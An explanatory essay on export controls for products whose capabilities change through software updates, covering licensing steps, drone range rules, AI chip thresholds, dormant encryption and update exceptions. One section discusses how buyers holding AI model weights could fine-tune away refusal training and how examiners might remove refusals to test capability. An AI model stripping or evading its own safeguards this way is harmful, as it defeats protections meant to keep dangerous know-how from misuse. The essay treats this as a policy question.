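# Export controls for AI whose use can change with a software update

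## What export controls are and why updatable products are hard for them

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or persons. They cover far more than weapons. Much of a licensing office's work concerns dual-use items, which are products, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Examples include machine tools, chemical reactors, drones and encryption software. The current American statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, uses a broader definition that covers any item with civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement applications.

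Congress also set out the purposes of the controls. They are meant to keep items from being used for weapons proliferation, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure, and military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies. They are also meant to preserve American military superiority and support foreign policy, including human rights. But in the same passage, Congress told officials to use controls only after fully considering the economic impact, and only as far as necessary. These instructions conflict when an ordinary commercial product could also be useful to an army. Products whose software can be updated after sale make the conflict worse, because so many of them could gain military uses.

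### How a licence decision works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the American rules for dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Part 732*, which takes exporters through the procedure, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. For an ordinary sale, the obligations depend on the first four factors.

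An exporter first checks whether a product matches any of the technical descriptions on the control list. If it does, it is subject to licensing. For example, entry 2B350 in the eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations) covers chemical reaction vessels, the tanks in which factories mix compounds. A vessel matches if it holds more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of glass, titanium, tantalum or another listed material. The code 2B350 is an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The 2 stands for materials processing and the B for production equipment. In 4E091, the American entry for certain AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99.

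The exporter then checks the destination. Each entry gives reasons for control, which for the vessel are chemical and biological weapons and anti-terrorism. The exporter looks up those reasons in a table called the Country Chart, and an X beside the destination means the shipment needs a licence.

Even when the cell is blank, an export may need a licence because of its end user or end use. A separate group of prohibitions applies to everything under the EAR, including EAR99 items, which are not on the list. An exporter may not ship to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use without permission (lawyers call such rules catch-all clauses), and may not proceed knowing that a violation is about to occur. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the case of Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software.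 BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, the agency's register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025, and the combined penalties and forfeitures were $140 million.

If the shipment needs a licence, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which BIS's *Part 740* defines as a standing authorisation to export a listed item under stated conditions. One exception covers small orders of the vessel, allowing up to $2,000 worth to go to most countries in a specified group. By using an exception, the exporter certifies that the sale meets its conditions, and BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence. A licence may carry terms, and breaking them is itself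 a violation.

Exporters usually classify their own products and are responsible for any mistakes. They can ask BIS for a classification, and BIS must provide one. BIS will also advise whether a particular end use, end user and destination would require a licence, but this advice does not commit it to granting one.

### The regimes and the statutes

The EAR are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which sets out the purposes above. Before then, BIS kept the regulations in force under emergency economic powers. The State Department controls weapons separately, so the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* distinguishes defence articles, which appear on the US Munitions List, from dual-use goods.

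Controls in one country achieve little if a buyer can get the same item from another, so governments coordinate their control lists. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies did this through a committee, COCOM, which restricted strategic exports to the Soviet bloc and disbanded in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it, with the broader and vaguer aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), it is voluntary and non-binding. It maintains two lists, and members carry out their commitments through national policy.

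Wassenaar is also slow. Its members decide by consensus and normally hold one plenary a year, usually in December, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. One government can therefore block a new entry. Members did revise the lists in 2025, and the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025) cites technological change as one consideration. But a software company may ship dozens of updates between plenaries.

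The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), created in 1987, is a similar arrangement for rockets, drones, and the equipment and software that go into them. It matters for updatable products because a drone's performance depends heavily on its software.

The European Union's export control statute, Regulation 2021/821, binds every member state directly, though national authorities issue most licences. Its technical content also comes largely from the international regimes. According to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*, another law firm's bulletin, an update that took effect on 15 November 2025 aligned EU rules with recent decisions of Wassenaar, the MTCR, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

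China controls exports through two systems. The first is a dual-use regime under the Export Control Law of 2020. It is much like those of the United States and the EU, with a control list, end-user rules and licences from the Ministry of Commerce. The second, under trade law, is a catalogue of technologies whose export the government prohibits or restricts, which can include technologies with no military use. A company that wants to move know-how out of China may have to check both.

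### Commodity, software, technology

American export law classifies every item as a commodity, software or technology. *Part 772*, BIS's glossary of the EAR, defines a commodity as any article, material or supply other than software and technology. Software is one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. A robot arm is a commodity, the program that drives it is software, and the engineering drawings for building it are technology.

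The label affects which rules apply. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, it has made an export (a deemed export), but this rule does not apply to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Publishing most software and information takes it outside the EAR, but a manufacturer cannot exempt a machine this way. Weights are hard to classify because a computer runs them much as it runs software, yet nobody wrote them as a program. BIS placed its entry for them under technology.

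"Export" also has a broader meaning than in everyday use. Under BIS's *Part 734*, it means any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including emailing a file abroad. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

US export jurisdiction covers all items of US origin, wherever they are, and many foreign-made products whose controlled American content exceeds 10 or 25 per cent of their value, depending on the destination. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea, and its compliance staff treated the finished machines as foreign-made. BIS held that they were American. Miller & Chevalier recount that the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about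 $252 million over unlicensed reexports.

### Weights and what people add to them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its architecture is the plan for combining them. Anyone with a copy of both and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's help. An open-weight model is one whose maker lets the public download the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour or skills, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what a larger model does. The user can attach or remove it without changing the original weights. "Skill module" is a looser term for any add-on that gives a general model or machine a particular ability. It may be an adapter, written instructions, ordinary code or a routine for a robot.

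A safeguard is training or a separate filter that makes a model refuse certain requests. Safeguards matter for licensing because a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent may still contain the knowledge to do so. Whether it can be used for that purpose then depends on whether someone can bypass or remove the safeguard.

### A decision taken at delivery

Nearly everything in the licence decision happens before delivery. The exporter classifies the item in its current form and checks the destination, user and use as far as they are known at the time. This works tolerably well for the reaction vessel. The buyer may lie about the use or resell the vessel to someone worse, but licensing officers have dealt with that risk for decades. The capacity of a 50-litre tank doesn't change after export, so a correct classification can still be relied on years later.

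A software update can change what a product does after it has been sold. The update may add a function that nobody reviewed, or take the product past a technical threshold that it fell short of when it was sold. This requires no physical shipment, and the same file can change thousands of units in a day. An owner who expects an inspection can also reinstall the old version beforehand.

Some definitions in the EAR already cover reprogramming. BIS counts a manipulating machine as a "robot" only if, among other things, its user can reprogram it without mechanical intervention, which excludes machines whose movements depend on fixed pins and cams. Under the glossary, a digital computer must likewise have stored instructions that can be modified. But these definitions treat reprogrammability as a property the product has on the day of export. They give officials no way to judge how a later program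 would change what the product does.

American control also continues to some extent after delivery. The definition of an in-country transfer plainly covers a change of end use inside the buyer's country, and BIS acknowledges in a note on software licence keys that changed or added features may affect an item's classification. These provisions have limited effect because a transfer needs a licence only if the item, the new user or the new use requires one, and somebody has to notice that the use has changed.

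Officials could judge each product by everything it might become. They would then have to control a general-purpose computer as strictly as the most dangerous program anyone could run on it, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's instruction to control only as far as necessary. Judging a product solely by what it does on the day of sale would control too little, because a seller could ship a capable machine without its sensitive functions and add them later with a software update.

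AI models are an extreme case. A robot's motors and battery limit what any program can do with it, but one set of model weights may already be usable for translation, programming and chemistry, and a buyer can extend its uses without changing any hardware. The United States has still tried to control models. A BIS rule of January 2025 covered certain weights and advanced chips, but the agency announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. In June 2026, the government issued an export order on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

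### A warehouse robot sold abroad

Suppose an American company builds a general-purpose robot with two arms, a wheeled base, cameras and an onboard AI model. A logistics firm in another country orders fifty of them to unload lorries and stack shelves. The seller classifies the robot, consults the Country Chart, screens the customer and asks what the robots are for. The customer answers truthfully, the checks turn up nothing harmful, and the seller ships the robots lawfully.

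Two years later, the same fifty machines may be doing something nobody reviewed. Retargeting means giving a product a new use after sale by changing its software. It can happen in three ways, which differ in who makes the change.

In a supplier update, the seller changes what the product can do. For example, a robot company might send out a release that lets its robot cross rough ground and follow a moving vehicle, because customers wanted help in their loading yards. Those abilities would also suit a military supply column. The company knows exactly what the update contains and is still subject to American law. But its staff may think of the release as maintenance on a product already sold, even though sending software out of the United States fits the definition of an export.

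When the owner modifies the robots, the seller may never learn of the change. For example, the logistics firm could win a contract with its country's defence ministry, record its workers handling artillery shells, and fine-tune the onboard model on the recordings until the robots can do the job. The hardware and the owner would be the same, and nothing would have crossed a border. If the change of use requires a licence, the firm and the ministry are best placed to know about it but have the least reason to report it.

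In the remaining route, a developer in a third country, with no connection to the seller or buyer, posts a skill module that enables this type of robot to patrol a fence and track people on foot. The logistics firm downloads and installs it. The seller never supplied a patrol robot, the owner wrote no code, and the developer exported no machine. The module does nothing until someone loads it onto a suitable robot, and if it contains no American software or technology, the EAR may not apply to the developer.

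## Classifying a product by its capability, its design or its software limits

A seller checking a product against the control list can judge it by the most its hardware could do, by what its maker designed it to do, or by what it will do with the software installed at delivery. These three judgements nearly always agree for a reaction vessel but often differ for a product limited by its software. Whether such a product needs a licence can then depend on which judgement the law requires.

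A drone sold for inspecting pipelines might carry enough fuel to fly 400 km but run software that turns it round 100 km from its launch point. A capability test would classify it as an aircraft with a 400 km range, a design test as a civilian inspection tool, and a test of its software limits as an aircraft that cannot go more than 100 km from its launch point. Export control law contains all three tests. The wording of each control-list entry determines which one applies, and governments have chosen differently for drones, chips and encryption.

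### What the hardware could do

The MTCR judges drones by capability. Its strictest controls cover Category I, the rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, these exports face a strong presumption of denial. A drone that can fly 300 km with a lighter load falls into Category II, where members have more discretion.

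Much therefore depends on how officials measure range. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), range is the greatest distance the drone can travel one way in stable flight, with a full tank, in still air and on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. Officials disregard operational restrictions and any limits from telemetry or data links. For example, a drone with enough fuel to fly 400 km has a range of 400 km even if its radio link fails at 50 km.

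Drone makers often misunderstand the MTCR definition of range. *UAVs and ITAR* (2014), an advisory from the law firm Wiggin and Dana on American rules that copy the definition, observes that operators usually quote the distance a drone can fly out and return safely. For the pipeline drone, that would be 200 km. Its official range is 400 km, even if it runs out of fuel at the end and crashes, because someone delivering a chemical weapon does not need the aircraft back.

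The definition does not mention onboard software. It excludes "operational restrictions" and "other external constraints". A maker could argue that flight software is part of the design and so not external, but that argument would be weak for a limit that a later update could delete. It also conflicts with guidance on the regime. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on the MTCR's list, tells officials to assess inherent capability, which may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications or the intended way of operating.

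The MTCR also has governments consider whether a buyer could trade payload against range. Suppose that the drone can lift 620 kg of fuel and cargo together and burns 0.4 kg of fuel per kilometre. A full tank of 160 kg takes it 400 km and leaves 460 kg for cargo, which is under the 500 kg line. But an operator could leave out 40 kg of fuel and load 40 kg more cargo. The remaining 120 kg of fuel would last for 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300 km, and the drone would be carrying exactly 500 kg. It belongs in Category I, although its brochure describes a smaller payload and its software allows only a quarter of the range. (Real fuel consumption varies with speed and weight, so an actual assessment takes more work.)

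Governments once disagreed about how to measure a missile's range. In 1998 France announced the sale of the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates. France and Britain, which had developed the missile together, calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 km. The United States calculated it at altitude and got more than 400 km, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Air is thinner higher up, so the same fuel takes a missile further. Jeffrey Lewis adds in *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) that the missile actually followed the higher path. France went ahead with the sale over American objections.

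Neither side was misreading the rules, because they did not define range. Members added definitions of range and payload at a plenary in Warsaw in September 2002. The Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* quotes Richard Speier, a former Defense Department official, who thought the wording about the most fuel-efficient flight profile had closed "some very important loopholes".

Governments still disagreed about sales after they agreed on the measurement. Lewis pieced together evidence that Britain had agreed by late 2009 to sell the same missile to Saudi Arabia, though neither government had confirmed it. In 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km/h as Category II, partly to sell more of them.

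A capability test also cannot count everything a product could be modified to do. FlightGlobal reported that Britain at first blocked the export of a GEC-Marconi missile to the Emirates because its range was close to 300 km, then cleared it after the company changed the missile's physical design to shorten the range. But physical changes, like software changes, can be reversible. Russia and India say their BrahMos missile has a range of 290 km, and Lewis quotes a Russian general who opposed selling it to other countries because a buyer could easily extend its range.

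The capability test works best where a physical feature limits every program a product might run. Field-programmable logic devices are chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, so the same part can end up in a phone mast or a radar. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) set the controls by the number of input and output connections (500 or more) or by how fast the chip can move data (200 gigabits a second or more). A later program cannot add connections to a finished chip. BIS dropped an older measure, the number of "system gates", because it considered it arbitrary. The test's weakness is that its thresholds become outdated as civilian chips improve, and two years later BIS had already raised the first one to more than 700 connections.

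### What the maker designed it to do

Many entries cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for some purpose. Under the MTCR's very narrow definition, equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. "Designed or modified" is wider and covers equipment with properties that make it fit for a particular application, even if it also has other uses. The annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which could also handle corrosive fluids in a factory. "Usable in" and "capable of" are wider still and cover anything suitable for the purpose, whether or not anyone configured it for that purpose.

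Whether a control covers a general-purpose machine can depend on whether the rule says "capable of", "designed or modified for" or "specially designed for". A warehouse robot that is strong and precise enough to assemble rocket motors, but was not designed or modified for that work, meets only the first test.

BIS uses "specially designed" more broadly, in two steps. The first step covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in an entry. It also covers any part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. The second step releases many of these parts and programs. For example, a part is released if it is equivalent to one already used in an unlisted product, or if its maker developed it as a general-purpose part. To rely on the developers' intent, the exporter needs documents from the time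 of development, so two identical components can be classified differently if only one company kept its design records.

The American rule on AI chips combines design with a measure of capability. Entry 3A090 uses a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Chip makers usually count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

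Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, it performs about half as many operations a second, but each number is twice as long, so its TPP is about the same.

A chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from avoiding the control by wiring together many small chips that each have a TPP below 4,800.

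A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside these controls if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Nvidia has used one chip design, the AD104, in both the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a chip area of roughly 295 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster, with a TPP of about 2,565 and a density of 8.7, but it is exempt because it is a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is also a gaming card, but its TPP of about 5,285 is over the limit for the exemption, so it is controlled.

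There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Without it, BIS would have to license millions of ordinary graphics cards. Gaming cards are also less convenient to run in large clusters. But buyers can use a card in ways its maker didn't intend. In late 2023, Chinese workshops were taking RTX 4090s apart and refitting them with coolers suited to servers.

Manufacturers can also design chips to fall below the control thresholds. The first version of BIS's chip rule, issued in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 for China with slower connections and the same processing speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with the present one. The A800's TPP is about 4,992, so its slower connections no longer kept it outside the controls.

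A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know what a customer's design is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centres. BIS (2026) later described three ways to overcome this presumption, which rely on approved chip designers, approved packaging companies or authorised designers who meet set criteria.

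In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave designers in places where advanced chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still describes the presumption in terms of chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, and none of the changes in BIS's summary alters the TPP formula. BIS now also uses TPP to measure the computing power that data centres supply to certain foreign customers, with a threshold of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

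Officials can check a performance figure much more easily than a designer's intention, for which no comparable test exists. Under a policy adopted in January 2026, BIS considers applications to sell certain chips to China case by case if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and it may choose a representative sample from each batch, according to JD Supra.

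### What the product will do as delivered

BIS judges some encryption products by their present configuration. Manufacturers often build the same router or telephone exchange for every market and sell its features separately. Every unit may contain the encryption, but it stays dormant until the customer buys a licence key. Controlling each dormant unit as if it were encrypting traffic would burden many sales for little benefit.

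The relevant entry, 5A002, covers products that protect data with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. A 2016 revision, which Export Law Blog reproduced, limited it to products whose encryption is usable without "cryptographic activation" or has already been activated. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* defines activation as a technique that enables an item's encryption through a mechanism implemented by the manufacturer. The mechanism must be uniquely bound to a single unit or to one customer who owns several. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key based on a serial number would qualify.

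Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 routers with dormant encryption to a telephone company. If only a key made for that company can switch the encryption on, the routers do not fall under 5A002.a on delivery, but they can once the company installs the key. The list also covers the key itself, as a "cryptographic activation token", when it would turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one. The manufacturer has therefore postponed the control decision until it sells the encryption, when it should know more about who wants it.

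The mechanism must also be secure. If a customer could enable the encryption by changing a setting or copying a key from another router, BIS would treat the encryption as present from the start. This condition is the most important, because without it almost any manufacturer could avoid the entry by hiding a menu option.

BIS and its partners introduced cryptographic activation in 2010. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), BIS acknowledged that the original definition had not explicitly excluded certain ways for a manufacturer to circumvent the controls, and it revised the definition and related entries to close the loophole. BIS did not describe these methods, but the mechanism must now be bound to one unit or one customer, which suggests that one method was probably to ship dormant products to many buyers and then unlock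 them all with a single key.

In other cases, governments have listed the software that supplies the sensitive function. Entry 2D002 covers software that lets an electronic device coordinate more than four axes of a machine tool at once for contour cutting, even when the software is already inside the device. The list can therefore cover the upgrade software without covering the ordinary controller it runs on. BIS (2014) added a similar entry for software that decrypts satellite navigation signals reserved for governments. Officials had found that receivers using those signals did not contain the decryption software, so a control on receivers did not cover it. The new entry applies whether the software is meant for a receiver or a secure server.

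### How well software locks have held

A lock that limits a product's performance can be valuable to its manufacturer, as thermal cameras show. These cameras help drivers and firefighters see in the dark, but they also help soldiers aim. US export rules release many uncooled models from the stricter camera entry if they show no more than nine frames a second. At that rate, a moving target jumps across the screen, while a leaking pipe looks the same as it would at a higher rate. Manufacturers commonly sell the same camera core in a fast version and a nine-frame version.

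Another release covers night-vision cameras for passenger cars. To qualify, a camera must work only in the vehicle its maker intended it for or in an authorised maintenance facility, and it must contain an active mechanism that disables it if someone removes it. Classification therefore depends on the camera's function, where it can operate and whether it has this mechanism. BIS adjusted the technical limits in 2015 so that more car cameras would qualify.

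A case from the same industry suggests some caution about software locks inside cameras. In 2013, hobbyists found that the FLIR E4, a cheap thermal camera, had essentially the same hardware as a much more expensive model. They edited a configuration file to raise its resolution from 80 × 60 to 320 × 240 pixels. The manufacturer had set the limit to protect its prices, not to comply with export law. But the owner of a camera limited for export has the same kind of access to the device, and possibly a stronger motive to remove the limit.

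Satellite-navigation receivers have a speed limit because a receiver that works at missile speeds could guide a missile. The MTCR controls airborne receivers capable of providing navigation information above 600 metres a second. Makers of civilian receivers have long kept their products below such limits with firmware that stops reporting a position when the receiver moves too fast. The regime has in practice tolerated this software cut-off, although its rule on drones disregards operational restrictions on range. Anyone with the right skills can also easily avoid the cut-off. Open-source programs such as GNSS-SDR do a receiver's signal processing on an ordinary computer, and a user can compile them without any limit.

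The best-known failure of this kind of lock occurred outside export control. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected when it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its mining speed, because the company wanted to keep the cards for gamers. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented the limiter's removal, so the limiter did not depend on the driver alone.

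Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia published a test driver that removed the limiter in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by mistake. It withdrew the driver, but miners had already downloaded it. Nvidia put a revised limiter on later cards, but by May 2022 a mining company had released software that restored their full speed.

Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that switched off the limiter on any suitable card, so nobody had to break the original handshake. Any lock that its maker can open carries this risk. Cryptographic activation reduces the damage by binding each key to one unit or customer, so a leaked key should not unlock everyone else's equipment.

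### A model that refuses

No American export control entry defines AI models by what they can help someone do. The entry for model weights, 4E091, was based on the amount of computation used in training, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026. Suppose a government wrote an entry for AI models that can give a chemist substantial help in making a nerve agent. A developer then trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but its weights still contain the relevant chemical knowledge.

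The model would belong on the list under a capability test, but its capability is hard to measure. The MTCR's approach to drones would suggest testing under conditions that favour the product, so an examiner would fine-tune a copy of the weights until the model stopped refusing, give it good prompts and tools, and have chemists score the answers. But nothing limits an examiner's fine-tuning the way a fuel tank limits a drone's range. With enough new data, the examiner would be adding knowledge of chemistry to the model instead of measuring what was already there. The rule would need to cap the data and computing power allowed in the test. Until governments agreed on the cap, two of them could examine the same weights and reach different answers, much as France and the United States did with one missile.

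A design test would probably clear the model, because it has many other uses and so could not be "specially designed" in the MTCR's sense. BIS's definition leaves more room for argument, particularly if the developer deliberately added chemistry data and recorded why. BIS also classed weights as technology, for which the EAR generally use the word "required". That word refers only to the portion peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Nobody can readily identify the portion of a large network that encodes knowledge of nerve agents, but an adapter trained solely on making them would be a much easier case. A design test could therefore catch the small adapter but not the model that supplies most of the capability.

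If officials looked only at the present configuration, the model's refusals would count in the developer's favour, and the result would depend on who holds the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep a filter on and lift it for one approved customer, which is close to cryptographic activation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so two products can differ mainly in such safeguards. But the customer of a hosted model receives its answers, not its weights, and the law treats remote access separately.

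Once a buyer has a copy of the weights, the comparison with a dormant router becomes much weaker. Refusal training has no key bound to a unit or customer. The buyer can fine-tune the model in private, as many times as it likes, and keep a version that works. If officials applied BIS's condition for encryption, they would have to treat an ability restricted only by refusal training as present on delivery. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and a reliable one would change this conclusion. But a licensing officer would need evidence that it could withstand years of attempts by people with their own copies, including by methods unknown at the time of export.

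## When a software update counts as a new export

A robot company that sends a new software release to a customer overseas has made an export, even if the robots left the country years ago. The usual checks apply to the new software, and if it needs a licence, there is a licence exception for updates.

### Fixing bugs for the original customer

The exception, in paragraph (c) of the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* (15 CFR 740.13), covers updates that are "intended for and are limited to correction of errors" in software that the company exported lawfully. A release with forty bug fixes and one new function doesn't qualify, because it is not limited to corrections. A fix for software that was exported illegally doesn't qualify either.

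The exception covers sending the update only to the consignee who received the original software. If the logistics firm with the fifty robots sells ten of them to a neighbour, the exception doesn't cover sending security fixes to the neighbour, who needs them just as much. A public download page also makes this condition hard to meet, because the company may not know who is downloading the file.

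Finally, the update may not "enhance the functional capacities of the original software". The section does not define functional capacities, so people could argue over whether greater speed or accuracy counts as an enhancement. But the section allows no enhancement, however small, so a company cannot use the exception to deliver a large improvement in small steps.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) already contained this wording, at a time when many customers still got their software on discs. Most consumer software never needs the update exception, because a neighbouring paragraph covers mass-market programs that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help. The exception therefore matters mainly for specialised products, such as the software in industrial machines. BIS also limits the exceptions available for items listed for missile reasons, so a maker of drone autopilots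 has to check whether even a bug fix qualifies.

Paragraph (a) lets an exporter send "operation software" to any destination where the equipment has lawfully gone, if the software is in object code and is the minimum necessary to operate the equipment. If a robot's storage fails, the seller can send another copy of the program that moves its arms. A package that lets the robot cross rough ground would not qualify, because the robot already works without it. The paragraph also covers the minimum technology for installation, operation, maintenance and repair, including training in those tasks, but not technology for development or production.

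Paragraph (g) lets an exporter send the same recipient another copy of technology, such as drawings or manuals, that the government has already authorised. A revised copy must concern the identical item, and the revisions must be "solely editorial" and add nothing to the content. The exporter must also have no reason to believe that the recipient has broken the terms of the original authorisation.

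This is much stricter than the rule for software. A company may correct a faulty program, but correcting a wrong temperature in a manufacturing manual arguably adds to the content. The difference could matter for AI models because BIS classed weights as technology in the entry it has since removed. If a future entry did the same, a developer could not easily rely on the bug-fix exception, which covers software. Retraining changes a model's weights throughout, so it would be hard to call the change editorial even if the developer only wanted to correct one mistake.

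### The Wassenaar exemption of 2017

The Wassenaar members took a different approach to updates when they had to fix a control on surveillance tools. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* traces that control to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 the members added entries related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then extract data or make the device run someone else's instructions.

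The entries cover systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* explains that any infected computer could otherwise have been an export violation, with the victim as the offender.

Security companies objected strongly when the United States proposed its own version in 2015, because they feared that the entries would catch ordinary defensive work. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*, the American government promised to try to get the entries deleted, but obtained only limited changes, dated December 2017. BIS adopted its version of the controls in 2022.

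One of the 2017 changes exempts software that is specially designed for, and limited to, providing updates or upgrades. The exemption has two conditions:

- The update or upgrade operates only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator of the system receiving it.
- Afterwards, the updated software is neither intrusion software nor one of the listed programs for handling it.

The exemption covers the program that delivers updates, which is the part that could resemble a listed tool. An antivirus company's updater replaces code on thousands of other people's computers and changes how the machines run. A spyware delivery system does much the same. The Just Security analysis of the 2013 controls gives the example of FinFisher, whose parent company told secret police agencies that it could covertly install spyware by exploiting weaknesses in software-update procedures. An engineer might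 struggle to tell the two programs apart by how they work, because the difference is that the computer's owner has given permission for the antivirus updater.

The Wassenaar exemption also allows upgrades, so the antivirus program's maker can add any number of functions as long as the program doesn't become something on the list. The American exception would not allow any new functions.

The rules differ because they start from different products. An exporter needs the American exception only when the software is already on the list. It will normally still be on the list after the update, so officials would learn little by checking the result. Because they approved the original or the law permitted it, they can rely on that earlier decision as long as the update changes nothing important. An updater for ordinary computers mostly replaces software that never needed a licence, so there is usually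 no approved version to compare with the new one. Wassenaar's members cared about whether somebody's computer ended up running spyware.

### Three updates that are hard to judge

Suppose a company finds a security hole in listed software for a machine tool. It fixes the hole by replacing a badly written routine, and the new routine also runs 15 per cent faster. The company could reasonably argue that it has corrected an error and that the software performs the same functions as before. BIS might reply that speed is a functional capacity, especially if the extra speed lets the tool cut shapes it couldn't cut before. A cautious exporter would send the fix without the extra speed and apply for a licence to export the faster version. The exporter would then have to maintain two versions, and the patch might be delayed.

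A rule based on the outcome would avoid this argument unless the patch took the product past a threshold, but an innocent patch can do that too. Suppose a thermal camera falls outside the stricter entry because it shows nine frames a second. If a more efficient program lets it show twelve, the camera loses that exclusion, even though the owner consented and the developer meant no harm. Under American law, an entry that covers only cameras also wouldn't necessarily cover the patch, because the company is exporting a file and the camera is already abroad. The encryption rules deal with this by listing the activation key itself.

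An update that improves everything slightly is a harder case. If the model already needs a licence, the American exception does not apply, because the update is meant to make the model more capable. A developer with monthly releases would then need twelve more authorisations a year, or a licence broad enough to cover them all.

Suppose governments instead control any model scoring at least 50 per cent on an official test of dangerous chemistry. The exported model scores 42 per cent, and each update adds two points. This outcome rule would allow the first three updates and control the fourth. It is more sensible than licensing every release, but it depends on precise measurement. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 45 per cent has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points. Testers would struggle to detect a two-point improvement and could easily put the model on the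 wrong side of the threshold. A longer test would help, although a developer could still stop at 49 per cent and let customers do the remaining fine-tuning.

The third hard case is an update that tightens a safeguard. If people have found a way to make a model answer questions it should refuse, the developer can fairly call this an error. The corrected model also does less than before, so the update seems to fit the American exception better than most. But if the developer decides to block a subject it previously allowed, it is changing its policy rather than correcting an error. Read literally, the exception wouldn't cover that update, even though the change makes the model safer. Retraining a model to refuse more may also improve its other abilities, so the developer would have to test for that.

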